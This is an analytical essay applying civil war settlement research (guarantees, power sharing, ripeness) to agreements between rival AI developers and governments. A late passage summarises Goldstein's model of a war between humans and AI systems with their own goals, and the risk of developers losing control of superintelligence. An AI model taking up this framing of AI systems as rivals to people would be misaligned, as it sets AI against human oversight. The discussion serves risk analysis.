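Britain was also not neutral, and Zimbabwe's whites saw it as leaning their way. Walter thinks this made them more confident that they would survive as a small minority, and she concludes that guarantors need not be strictly impartial. A researcher interviewed by IGCC, the University of California's institute on global conflict, warns that an outsider seen as favouring the government will not be a credible guarantor. The two views are compatible if the guarantor favours the side that will be weaker after the settlement, which in Zimbabwe was the side leaving office.

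### Sharing power after the guarantor leaves

In 1997 Walter was mainly concerned with how the warring sides could survive disarmament. *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (Walter, 1999) adds a problem that begins after disarmament. Whoever wins the first election controls the ministries, the police and the money, and can use them to prevent a fair second election. Foreign troops may have protected everyone until polling day, but they will eventually go home.

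A new constitution offers little reassurance because it depends on the people it restrains to respect it. Walter therefore expects former enemies to demand shares of power that do not depend on winning. They may ask for a fixed number of ministries, half the posts in the new army, or continued control of the regions they already hold. Granting such demands is also evidence of a party's intentions, since a party that plans to rule alone would be unlikely to do so. She also advises outsiders not to insist on full disarmament, because weapons that both sides can see may frighten them less than the suspicion that the other side has hidden some.

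In 13 of the 17 wars with talks, according to the 1999 article, the enemies settled the main issues, but they carried out only eight of these settlements. The five that failed were in Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda. None of the five had an outside guarantee that held. The settlements in Greece, China and Laos were also vague about who would hold power, whereas those in Chad and Uganda were specific. Uganda's 1985 accord created a new national army and divided the seats on the military council. It called for peacekeepers from four countries. Britain and Canada declined, Kenya and Tanzania sent nobody, and the parties never implemented the terms.

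When a settlement guarantees each side a share of power, two parties that can block each other may get very little done, and groups that did not fight in the war can be left out. Cambodia's two prime ministers fought each other inside a shared government from 1993 until a coup in 1997. Walter notes that recent enemies may like paralysis, because a government that cannot act cannot harm them. She expects the arrangement to fail eventually unless it becomes more flexible, so the terms that persuade people to stop fighting may be poor ones for governing twenty years later.

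Walter's 2002 book extends the period to 1992 and separates the decision to start talks from the decisions to sign and to implement. About 62 percent of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of these. Walter also softened her 1997 claim that talks "always" succeeded with a third party's help to "almost always". In 1997 she thought that only peacekeepers backed by a promise to use force could help end a war, but from 1999 she wrote of outsiders who enforce or verify disarmament, which would give inspectors a larger role.

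### How far to trust the numbers

Six successes in six cases are too few to show that guarantees are reliable. If guarantees failed a third of the time, six successes in a row would still happen about one time in eleven. The comparison with unguaranteed talks is stronger evidence that guarantees helped. If they made no difference, the chance that all six guaranteed talks would be among the eight that succeeded is about 1 in 440.

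That calculation relies on Walter's classification, which depends partly on hindsight. She counted massive foreign forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, so a large force that failed to bring peace would not have appeared in the table as a failed guarantee. She treats Chad as a case without a guarantee, although its 1979 accord came with the promise of a neutral force from Guinea, Benin and Congo. The force did not arrive on schedule, and the new government soon collapsed. Her treatment of Chad is reasonable for testing whether protection works, but negotiators have to decide whether to sign before they know if the troops will come.

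If Chad counts as a failed guarantee and Lebanon in 1976 as a failed settlement, then five of the seven settlements with a guarantee succeeded, compared with two of the ten without one. Guarantees still look valuable on this count, but no longer infallible.

A harder objection is that outsiders may offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway, a selection effect that would give guarantors credit for choosing easy cases. Walter replies that if the cases were easy, enemies should have carried out their agreements as soon as they had settled the political issues. Instead, they tended to leave security until last and found it the hardest part. Sudan's rebels and the Patriotic Front both held out for a guarantee. In Chad, the factions had formed a joint government and begun to withdraw from the capital before implementation stopped for lack of peacekeepers. Walter also finds no obvious type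 of war that attracted guarantors, who offered guarantees after both short and long wars and both high and low death tolls.

These replies make it unlikely that guarantees had no effect, but they don't fully answer the objection. Governments know things about a peace process that don't show up in death tolls. Britain and Canada, for example, may have stayed out of Uganda because they could see that the accord was failing.

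### Peacekeepers in a larger set of wars

Fortna tackled the selection problem with many more cases. Her data cover 115 spells of peace after civil wars since 1944, including wars that ended in victory or an informal truce. In the raw data, war resumed in 42 percent of cases without peacekeepers and 39 percent of cases with them. For UN missions alone, war resumed slightly more often with a mission than without one.

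Peacekeepers mostly went where peace was hard to keep. Peace tends to last longer after a clear victory, when one side can no longer fight, but the UN rarely sent troops in those cases. Among post-Cold War cases with no clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 with them. After controlling for such differences, Fortna found that peacekeeping made an important contribution to lasting peace. By the time of her interview with Legatis (2011), in *Q&A*, the estimate was that peacekeeping halves the risk of a return to war. If outsiders tend to choose hard cases, a simple comparison understates what they achieve, which is the opposite of the bias Walter's critics suspected.

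Peacekeeping is a broader category than a guarantee because it includes unarmed observers who could not punish anyone. In Fortna's uncorrected figures, war resumed after 2 of 8 observer missions and 6 of 13 missions with a mandate to impose peace by force. These figures don't support the idea that more force is always better, though the numbers are tiny and the forceful missions may have faced the worst conflicts. The number and type of personnel probably also influence how well a mission works, as Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) argue in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*.

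*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* uses the region to question whether peace requires forceful guarantees at all. By Walter's own figures, the outside force in Nicaragua was about 800 paratroopers and 260 unarmed peacekeepers, who could hardly have defeated a national army. Walter can answer that the Contras had their own zones and did not have to disarm at once, so they needed less protection from abroad. That answer fits her pattern of strong terms and weak guarantees, but she would also be conceding that a guarantor may not need to be able to win a war.

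*How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (Matanock and Lichtenheld, 2022) examined UN-led missions from 1989 to 2012 and found that military coercion was neither common nor necessary for peace. Many missions instead made political, economic or legal benefits conditional on each side's compliance with the peace process. The risk of renewed war was lower where missions did this, whether or not they also had permission to use force. Matanock and Lichtenheld controlled for the selection effects they could observe, and the result held, but they could not rule out others.

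Researchers now mostly agree that outsiders help. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020), a review, treats that question as largely settled and calls for more work on how, when and why peacekeeping succeeds. The answer matters for any attempt to copy it, because troops at an assembly point can protect a side that has no other protection, while the threat to withhold aid or recognition works only on a side that needs them. A government rebuilding after a civil war often needs both, but the United States and China would be much harder to pressure this way.

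## Whether sharing power in more ways makes peace last

Walter's pattern of strong terms and weak guarantees is based on six settlements. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied more, trying to cover every civil war since 1945 that had ended in a negotiated settlement. In *Stabilizing the Peace After Civil War*, Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild (2001), like Walter, accepted that guarantors help but worried about who would control the state's armed force afterwards.

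### Thirty-eight settlements

In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) examined the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of the four dimensions of power sharing each settlement included and compared this count with the number of months peace lasted.

They defined the dimensions of power sharing broadly. According to *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019), a review written for mediators, they counted proportional shares of civil service posts as political power sharing, ordinary decentralisation as territorial, and programmes for disarming fighters as military. Two settlements with the same number of dimensions could therefore differ a good deal in how much power changed hands.

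Peace tended to last longer when a settlement shared power in more ways. Third-party guarantees also helped, both here and in the 2001 study, but they did not fully explain the link between power sharing and lasting peace. Few of the settlements shared no power at all, so the comparison is mostly between those that shared it in a few ways and those that shared it in many. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, counts more than 30 cases of power sharing in these data.

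In *Crafting Peace* (2007), Hartzell and Hoddie extended the period to 1999 and reported that the number of power-sharing institutions was the most consistent predictor of lasting peace. They also found that fighting resumed after 13 of the 38 settlements (34 percent) and 32 of the 55 military victories (58 percent). Most of the victories came before 1990 and most of the settlements after, so peace had more years to break down after a victory. This may explain why their result seems to contradict Fortna, who found that peace lasts longer after a clear victory.

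### How survival analysis handles time

Percentages like these treat Greece, which had been at peace for fifty years when the data ended, the same as Kosovo, which had been at peace for seven months. Survival analysis avoids this by estimating the hazard, which is the chance that peace breaks down in a given month if it has lasted until then. Kosovo counts as a peace that lasted at least seven months, with no assumption about what happened afterward.

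In the version that Hartzell and Hoddie used for the book, known as the Cox model, the hazard in month t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Here h₀(t) is the hazard when all the x's are zero, x₁ is the number of dimensions, and the other x's are control variables. The hazard ratio is exp(b₁). If it were 0.8, each further dimension would cut the risk of war at any given time by a fifth, and four dimensions would cut it by 59 percent, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41.

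The formula assumes that adding a fourth dimension helps by the same proportion as adding the first, and that it doesn't matter which dimensions an agreement includes. Hoddie and Hartzell dropped the second assumption in a 2005 article, which Kane summarises, and estimated the effect of each dimension separately. They detected an effect for territorial and military power sharing, but not for political or economic power sharing. The political result surprised them. They suggested that a government can do less harm to its former enemies when those enemies hold some of the territory or some of the armed force.

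Several later studies reproduced the findings that peace lasts longer when a settlement shares power in more ways, and that sharing territorial and military power matters more than sharing other kinds. The second finding may partly explain the first. Even if only territorial and military terms mattered, peace would still tend to last longer under settlements that share power in more ways, because those settlements are more likely to include these terms.

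The control variables should separate the effect of the settlement's terms from the effects of the war and the country. The book controlled for whether the conflict was ethnic, how long and how intense it was, life expectancy, the level of democracy and the presence of peacekeepers. *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)* (Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020) later reused these controls. The book also controlled for whether the Cold War had ended. These are a lot of effects to estimate from thirteen breakdowns of peace, and interpreting one or two cases differently could have changed the result noticeably.

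### Why more terms might help

Hartzell and Hoddie expect peace to last longer when a settlement shares more kinds of power, mainly because any kind left out remains a threat. In a country with frequent military coups, a group with seats in the cabinet but no officers in the army has little protection. The terms support each other because each one protects against a danger that the others don't.

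Like Walter, they also treat concessions that require sacrifice as evidence of a party's intentions. In 1996 the Philippine government gave the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF), another rebel group on Mindanao, more autonomy than it had been willing to consider before. The MNLF in turn gave up its demand for a separate state, and many of its members attacked the deal as a façade of self-rule. Hartzell and Hoddie add that countries coming out of civil war often have few working institutions, so former enemies need new ones to settle future disputes.

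Kane describes another argument from research on comprehensive peace agreements, that reforms in many areas protect the parties if any one reform fails.

These arguments favour different agreements. Suppose an agreement has four terms, each with a 30 percent chance of failing. If the terms fail independently and any one of them is enough to keep the peace, the agreement fails less than 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently but each covers a separate danger, all four must hold, and something goes wrong 76 percent of the time. Dropping a term would not help, because the danger it covered would be left unaddressed. If all four depend on the goodwill of the same president, they fail together, and four terms are no safer than one. If concessions work by showing that each side will make sacrifices for peace, then how much a side gives up matters more than what the concession covers,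 and adding terms that require no sacrifice reassures no one.

DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen (2009), in *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements*, questioned the cumulative argument because they expected agreements to fail sooner when their terms require the government to give up more and are harder to carry out. A large concession could reassure the rebels at signing but tempt the government to back out a year later.

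### A test with 286 agreements

Fontana and colleagues repeated the book's main analysis with new data. They collected 286 political agreements that parties in 60 countries signed between 1989 and 2016, and looked at whether violent conflict resumed within five years. Their count of the ways an agreement shares power covers six areas: politics, the military, the economy, the courts, the civil service, and commissions such as the bodies that oversee ceasefires. They left out territorial self-government because it spreads power without requiring joint decisions. Including it did not change their overall conclusion.

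The hazard ratio for each additional area was 0.83, in the same direction as Hartzell and Hoddie's finding, but it was not statistically significant. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.59 to 1.19.

In a study cited by Kane, 58 percent of peace agreements ended the violence for at least five years. For an agreement with that average 42 percent risk of failure, one more area of power sharing would lower the risk to about 37 percent on the central estimate. The interval runs from 27 to 48 percent, so Fontana and colleagues neither confirmed the cumulative effect nor ruled it out.

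Their data may also obscure any link between sharing power in more ways and lasting peace. The data include nearly five agreements per country on average, because peace processes often produce a series of documents. A narrow agreement that completes an earlier, broader one gets a low count, even though the parties are sharing power in many ways. The data also include agreements that followed coups and disputed elections, where disarmament may never have been the main problem.

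When Fontana and colleagues entered the six areas separately, only commissions had a clear effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.36. This effect seemed to depend on which groups had seats on them. The Ceasefire Commission in Burundi's 2000 agreement, for example, brought together the government, the armed movements, the United Nations and two African bodies. Fontana and colleagues suggest that commissions often start work soon after the signing, so the parties are more likely to carry out this part of the deal. Politicians can also leave unpopular decisions to commissions.

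This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result. Six separate tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Military power sharing had a hazard ratio of 2.3, which would mean more war, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. It still fits poorly with the 2005 finding that military terms are among the most useful.

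### Fear, cost and whether the parties keep their promises

Power sharing mainly reduces each side's fear of being cheated. In *Fostering Peace After Civil War*, Mattes and Savun (2009) distinguish terms that do this, which also include guarantees, from terms that make another war more costly, such as keeping the two armies apart. In Fearon's bargaining model, terms of the second kind raise c_A or c_B, a side's cost of war, and so widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. They can do this even if neither side trusts the other.

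Mattes and Savun studied agreements from 1945 to 2005 and found that cost-raising terms reduced the chance of renewed war. Political power sharing looked the most promising of the fear-reducing terms, but Hoddie and Hartzell had found no detectable effect from it.

Sambanis thinks such disagreements often come from researchers counting different things. Hartzell and Hoddie found over 30 cases of power sharing after civil war, while Fearon and Laitin found nine for roughly the same period. Some researchers count every formal rule, and others count only the rules that people follow. Cyprus has been divided since a Turkish invasion in 1974, but one influential dataset treats it as a leading example of inclusive power sharing from 1975 to 2010 because its 1960 constitution is technically still in force.

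*Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict* (Kumek, Duran and Çiçek, July 2026) covers both what the parties to peace agreements promised and what they carried out. It examines 34 comprehensive agreements from 1989 to 2012, looking for combinations of conditions that usually accompanied success instead of estimating an average effect for each condition. Half of the agreements were followed by fifteen years without armed conflict, defined as fighting that kills at least 25 people in a year. The paper records three kinds of power sharing: political, economic and military. The table below sorts its published scores by the number of kinds.

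| Kinds of power sharing in the agreement | Agreements | Followed by 15 years without conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| One | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 13 | 6 |
| Three | 10 | 5 |

The success rate is about half in every row, so the table gives little sign that agreeing to share power in more ways has a large effect on whether peace lasts. But these figures are unadjusted, and parties to the worst conflicts may have needed the broadest agreements, which could hide an effect.

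The result changes when the same scores are split into two groups, according to whether the parties carried out more or less than about four-fifths of their agreement over the following ten years.

| | Parties carried out about four-fifths or more | Parties carried out less |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three kinds of power sharing | 9 of 12 succeeded | 2 of 11 succeeded |
| One kind or none | 2 of 4 succeeded | 4 of 7 succeeded |

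Broad agreements did well when the parties kept to them and very badly when they did not. Some of this gap reflects reverse causation, since parties stop carrying out an agreement once they are fighting again. But narrow agreements show no such gap, though there are only eleven of them. A broad agreement may give each side more to lose from broken promises, and more broken promises to notice.

Kumek and colleagues describe two successful combinations that include power sharing. Both require at least two kinds of power sharing and a high level of implementation. One adds wide-ranging reforms of the state, and the other adds strong international assistance. It is hard to tell how much these additions matter, because only Djibouti's 1994 agreement, which was followed by a single year of conflict, met the two shared requirements without either addition.

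Peace did not last after the agreements in Cambodia in 1991, Angola in 1994 or Sierra Leone in 1996, despite power sharing and foreign help. It did last in Guatemala and Nepal, where the agreements shared little power but included extensive reforms and international assistance.

Whether the 1996 Philippine agreement succeeded depends on how success is defined. It included all four dimensions, and *Crafting Peace* uses it as the main example of a settlement that worked. Kumek and colleagues, however, give it the lowest score of their 34 cases, probably because other groups on Mindanao, including the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, kept fighting for years, even if the agreement held between those who signed it.

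### Which came first, the terms or the prospect of peace

The selection effect that complicates the evidence on guarantors also affects these comparisons, because enemies do not choose their terms at random. Broad agreements may look better than they are if sides that already want peace find it easier to agree on many forms of power sharing. They may also look worse than they are, since sides that are terrified of each other may insist on protection in every area. Researchers can control for these differences only if they can measure them, and nobody has a good measure of how much the two sides want to stop fighting.

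Mueller and Rauh (2023), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, studied more than 440 power-sharing agreements from 1989 to 2020 and tried to correct for how much danger a country was in when its leaders signed. Of these agreements, 73 were comprehensive, meaning that the parties tried to settle the main issues of the conflict. Governments and rebels hardly ever sign a power-sharing agreement in a peaceful country. The chance of an agreement within the next three months was around 6 percent in the months that Mueller and Rauh's forecasts rated as most dangerous, and close to zero in a typical month. Violence did not stop completely after almost 90 percent of the agreements, but this may partly reflect the danger the countries were already in.

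Their comparison has three steps. They forecast the violence in each country month by month, using only what was known at the time about earlier violence. They then matched the months in which parties signed an agreement with equally dangerous months in which nobody did. Finally, they compared how violence changed in the two groups:

effect = (after − before, with an agreement) − (after − before, without one).

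The estimated effect of a comprehensive agreement was largest at the end of the first year. By then, the chance of any deaths from political violence in a given month was about 20 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the intensity of violence was nearly 60 percent lower. The average reduction in the chance of deaths over the twelve months was 14 points. For power-sharing agreements of all kinds, the average was about 9 points, with only weak statistical support.

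This is better evidence that agreements reduce violence than a simple comparison would be, but it is weaker evidence that sharing power in more ways helps. Comprehensive agreements do share power in more ways, but they are also more likely to include human rights provisions and court reforms. Foreign governments may also send aid or peacekeepers at the same time, and the method counts the effect of that help as part of the agreement's effect.

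The matching also cannot account for whether the leaders had already decided to stop fighting. Mueller and Rauh partly address this with a second set of forecasts, which drew on millions of news articles. These did not predict the fall in violence either, so if the leaders had already decided, there was little sign of it in the news.

The longest comparison ends after 18 months, which is too early to judge whether peace will last. In Angola, the parties signed seven successive power-sharing agreements. Deaths sometimes fell sharply after a signing, but then the war resumed.

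Some scholars think power sharing does harm. Rothchild, who worked with Hartzell and Hoddie on the 2001 study, later wrote with Philip Roeder that it can be an "impediment to peace" because it hardens the divisions between groups and rewards leaders who refuse to compromise. Selway and Templeman found in 2012 that the kind of institutions Lijphart recommended made political violence worse. Wucherpfennig replies in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* that such results can arise because governments share power mainly with groups they fear, and these groups are more likely to rebel whatever the government does.

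His model makes the argument precise. A government decides whether to offer a rival group a share x of power, and the group then decides whether to fight. The group would win with probability p, and fighting costs it c. Its confidence that the government will honour the offer is Ω, a number from 0 to 1 that plays much the same part as q in the earlier numerical example. A group with no share of power fights if p is greater than c. A group that has received an offer stays peaceful if

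Ωx ≥ p − c.

A group with a 40 percent chance of winning and war losses of 0.1 values fighting at 0.3. An offer of 0.4 of the power will keep it peaceful if Ω is at least 0.75. If its chance of winning is 60 percent, fighting is worth 0.5, and the same offer fails even if the group fully believes it. If its chance is only 5 percent, it will not fight anyway, so the government need not offer it anything. Governments therefore share power with groups of middling strength and leave out both weak groups and those that would fight regardless. When promises are not very credible, sharing works best between sides of roughly equal strength, because each can punish the other.

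Wucherpfennig estimated a statistical version of this model with data on 853 ethnic groups from 1946 to 2017. After he accounted for the governments' choices, sharing executive power reduced the risk of civil conflict. An ordinary estimate understated the reduction by almost 20 percent. The correction depends on the model being right, and the model has only one challenger and measures a group's strength by its share of the population. Even so, the result weakens the critics' case considerably, because the bias seems to make power sharing look less effective than it is.

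He tested one dimension, so his result does not show that four are better than one. But it may help explain why researchers disagree about political power sharing. Wucherpfennig counted groups that held government posts, whether or not an agreement had promised them any, while Hoddie and Hartzell counted promises in settlements.

### Choosing a mix

The reasons behind the cumulative finding are more useful to a designer than the number of dimensions. Hartzell and Hoddie's strongest argument is about threats that an agreement leaves uncovered, and it suggests starting with a list of the ways each side could still ruin the other after signing. For example, two AI companies might set up a joint board to approve large training runs while one of them owns all the computers. The weaker company would gain little from a share of the owner's profits, because the owner could ignore the board and stop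 the payments on the same day. Some control over the computers would protect it better, even though the agreement would have two dimensions in either case.

The insurance argument works only if one term can fail without the others failing too. A single government might be able to cancel board seats, access to computers and a share of revenue with one order. A designer could place some of these terms under a different authority, or give the weaker side something at the start so that it doesn't depend on a later handover.

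Each extra term is also another promise to keep. Of 11 broad agreements that the parties largely failed to carry out, 2 succeeded. This is a reason to leave out terms that neither side expects to fulfil, even if they would make the agreement look more generous, and to include a few that the parties can fulfil within weeks. A joint commission is one candidate, although the evidence for commissions comes from a single study. Mattes and Savun's results suggest adding at least one term that leaves a party worse off if it cheats, so that the peace does not depend entirely on reassurance.

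An agreement's limits on what anyone in power may do could be more valuable than the seats and shares it gives rivals. Mueller and Rauh cite work by Scott Gates and colleagues, who separated these kinds of rules and found that the limits had the strongest association with less violence. A rival that fears losing everything might accept a smaller share of the decisions if nobody, including the winner, could use superintelligence against it.

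## How AI developers differ from the sides in a civil war

Two AI companies in San Francisco can take each other to court, but no court could stop the US or Chinese government. AI developers differ from each other in this respect almost as much as they differ from governments and rebels, so the lessons of civil war settlements depend on which developers are bargaining.

### Three pairs of rivals

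If two companies under one government, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to limit their training runs and one cheats, the government can fine it or shut down its data centres. Neither company has an army to give up. They might hand over chips or model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model), but losing these would threaten their business, not their lives. If the deal failed, a company that had kept its chips and staff could start training again, although some investors and engineers might have left. In all three respects, these companies are better placed than a government and rebels in a civil war. But a company with superintelligence could become stronger than the government that is supposed to enforce the agreement.

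Companies under different governments, such as Anthropic and Moonshot AI, have no common authority over them. Each government can punish its own company but may prefer to protect it, and an American judge cannot close a data centre in China. Because the companies rely on their governments for protection, a serious agreement between them would need the consent of both governments. A company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot does, would also find it harder to return to its starting position, because it cannot take the weights back.

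Two states have no authority above them, but as Walter pointed out, states that make peace keep their armies, while rebels eventually have to give theirs up. The United States and China could limit AI research and keep all their missiles. If the agreement collapsed, they would still be able to deter each other, unless one of them had secretly built a system that could defeat the other's nuclear forces. The other state would then be as exposed as disarmed rebels, even though it had kept its weapons.

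### Speed, secrecy and newcomers

In a civil war settlement, the most dangerous shift in power usually comes from the agreement itself, when one side disarms. Between AI developers, it could come from research and happen within months. Powell found that shifts of this kind are the most likely to prevent a bargain. Negotiators can spread disarmament over a longer period, but they can slow research only if the agreement covers it. A deal that divided the profits but did not limit research would therefore leave the main problem unsolved.

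Secrecy also makes a deal harder, since AI developers can hide their strength better than armies that have fought each other for years. Companies currently reveal some of their progress because they release models to earn money and outsiders quickly test them. A pause in releases would cut off this information just when each side most wanted to know what the other was doing.

Even when a rival releases models regularly, its capabilities are hard to judge. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). About ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China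 just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Building websites is a different skill from attacking computers, so Amodei may have been right. But American policymakers had taken comfort in similar estimates of China's lag, and a government that relied on them would have been unpleasantly surprised.

The winner's gain in a race to superintelligence may be permanent. Angola's parties kept returning to war but signed seven power-sharing agreements, whereas AI developers may have only one attempt. That permanence is a reason to accept a guaranteed share while nobody knows who will win. But it also makes cheating more tempting once a side thinks it can win by cheating, because the loser may never be able to retaliate.

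New entrants make a deal between two leading AI developers less secure. Other rebel groups also kept fighting after the Mindanao settlement, but they did not start with a copy of the government's best weapons. When Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, it allowed other organisations to run and modify the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Those organisations would still need a great many computers. Moonshot itself ran short of them within three days of unveiling the model and stopped accepting new subscribers. The newcomers most likely to upset an agreement are therefore other large companies and states, and two leaders who wanted to pause would have to bring them in or find a way to limit their access to chips.

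### A danger that the rivals share

The clearest difference in favour of a deal is that the winner of a civil war usually gets to govern, while the winner of an AI race might lose control of the system it built, in which case both sides would lose.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict of this kind, between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals of their own. In the model, a war destroys a fraction d of the resources in dispute, so a side that expects to win with probability p values fighting at p(1 − d). If the sides rate their own chances so highly that their two estimates add up to more than 1/(1 − d), no split will satisfy both, as in the earlier example of two overconfident developers.

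The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shared danger would help two rival developers reach a deal. Let d be the share of the prize that they expect to lose by racing, and suppose a deal would avoid this loss. If both put d at 5 percent, they cannot agree once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 105 percent. If both put it at 50 percent, even two governments that were each certain of winning could find an acceptable split, though they would still have to trust each other to keep it. The danger encourages a deal only to the extent that leaders believe in it, and a leader who thinks that only the rival's engineers would lose control has little reason to compromise.

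Goldstein sees three reasons why humans and AI systems might fail to make peace:

- They could disagree about who would win. No such war has ever happened, and a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory.
- AI systems could suddenly become much stronger, so humans would not trust them to keep today's bargain.
- The two sides might lack obvious places to stop. Countries at war have often spared each other's cities or refrained from using nuclear weapons, but an AI system may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return.

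The first two reasons also apply to rival developers. Two governments with untested AI weapons could easily disagree about the odds. The third mostly doesn't apply, because the United States and China have the same kinds of things to lose, as do two companies with data centres. Developers should therefore find it easier to agree on matching limits, although some limits are clearer than others. A ban on all large training runs might be easier to defend than a cap at some number of calculations, since someone can always argue for a slightly higher number.

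Two of Goldstein's remedies are to measure AI capabilities better and to limit how quickly they grow. Rival developers would want both for their own reasons, so one agreement could reduce the danger they face from each other and from AI systems. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a part in democratic institutions, partly because a conflict with them could take the form of a civil war inside an existing country. AI systems would then be a party to power sharing, but it is hard to see how today's rivals could negotiate on behalf of systems that do not exist yet.

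Goldstein's model applies only while the two sides have comparable power. A side that is far stronger has no reason to bargain, just as people do not bargain with ants. If one developer may soon be that far ahead of the others, the developers have to reach an agreement before then.

### Stuck and suffering

AI developers have not yet learned from a war how much fighting each other would hurt them, and this makes a deal harder. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that enemies begin serious talks only when they feel trapped in a "mutually hurting stalemate", where neither side thinks it can escalate to victory and the deadlock hurts both, though perhaps not equally. Each must also believe that the other is willing to look for a way out. These conditions only get talks started. To conclude the talks, negotiators have to offer the sides an attractive future, because pain alone tends to produce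 unstable agreements.

El Salvador shows how such a moment can arise. In November 1989 the rebels launched the largest offensive of the war and fought their way into the capital. They failed to bring down the government or start a popular uprising, but the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. The United Nations official who mediated the peace thought that negotiation became possible then.

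Some critics, including Walter, have called the theory circular, because anyone can explain failed talks by saying the moment was not ripe. Zartman replies that researchers can look for ripeness before talks begin, for instance in what leaders say about their losses and their chances of winning. But he accepts that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come.

The leading American companies are close enough that they might seem to be in a stalemate. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic first on its overall index with 58 points and OpenAI second with 57. Google took the lead a day later with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November, Anthropic was first again, followed by OpenAI and then Google, which had 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with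 Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Anthropic's new model scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

Chinese developers are a little further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before, so a single figure depends heavily on who released a model last. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January.

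The gap between open and closed models is harder to interpret when it is measured in points. When Artificial Analysis updated its index in October, the gap grew from 3 points to 12, largely because the tests had changed. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. All these figures describe released models, but a government that wants to know whether its rival is about to get far ahead would care more about unreleased ones.

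So the rivals are close, but they aren't deadlocked. The top score rose by seven points in a few weeks, and each new model gives its developer some reason to hope that the next one will pull far ahead. The race also isn't obviously hurting them yet. Moonshot's trouble in July was too much demand from paying customers. Stopping alone is also risky when the lag is about three months. If the American companies paused for that long and Moonshot kept up its recent pace, Moonshot would roughly catch up.

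South Africa is a more hopeful example. The government and its opponents negotiated from 1990 to 1994 because both saw a catastrophe coming, though casualties had not yet forced them to negotiate. Fear of losing control of AI could have the same effect. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model and OpenAI's support for guardrails suggest that some of this fear already exists inside the companies. Still, Zartman considers early settlements unpromising in general, because leaders seldom feel enough pressure before the damage is done. The usual ways of increasing the pressure are also risky because they sometimes make a side more determined, as American pressure did in Iran during the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981. American limits on chip sales could similarly persuade China to hold out.

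Governments, investors and suppliers of computing power could recognise a stalemate between AI companies before the companies do, especially if they bear more of the risk than the companies and receive less of the glory. In a study of Zimbabwe that Zartman discusses, Stephen Stedman found that a side's foreign backers could recognise a stalemate before the side itself did.

### If a lead is not decisive

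Superintelligence might not give its owner a decisive advantage, though much of the case for a deal depends on the fear that it would. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021 without defeating them. It was also the only country with nuclear weapons after 1945, but only until the Soviet Union built its own in 1949. Chinese models are three months behind American ones, which suggests that a lead in AI could be even harder to keep.

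These examples are only partly reassuring. Afghanistan was a limited war, and the United States would presumably have used much more of its strength if its survival had been at stake. The three-month lag comes from a period when people still did much of the research. If AI made research ten times faster for the leader alone, a three-month lead could grow to the equivalent of two and a half years of ordinary progress before the rival reached the same point.

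If a lead is not decisive, a deal becomes less urgent but easier to keep. A state that discovered cheating would have time to catch up, so it could sign with less trust, as in the earlier numerical example. States would also have less need for the protections that rebels demand before they disarm. The shared danger might shrink a little too, since a system too weak to help the United States overpower China might also be too weak to overpower everyone itself. But it could still do enormous damage, so the rivals would still have a reason to slow down together.

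Nobody can settle this question in advance. It seems safer to design an agreement for the harder case, in which one successful act of cheating could be decisive, even if some of its terms may be stricter than necessary. The table below sorts the main civil war findings by how well they would apply to such an agreement.

| Finding from civil wars | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals may reject a deal they both prefer because promises do not bind (Fearon, Powell) | Well | The logic needs only a prize and no reliable enforcer, so it fits two states best and two companies under one government least. |
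| A side signs more readily if it can protect itself should the deal fail (Walter) | Well | A developer can keep some chips, staff and model weights in reserve. |
| Any threat that an agreement leaves out remains dangerous (Hartzell and Hoddie) | Well | A share of the profits gives little protection if the rival can continue its research in secret. |
| The transition period is the most dangerous (Walter) | Partly | States keep their weapons, but a rival's breakthrough could make those weapons useless. |
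| Outside guarantees help settlements succeed (Walter) | Partly | Two companies can have a government above them, but two nuclear powers cannot. |
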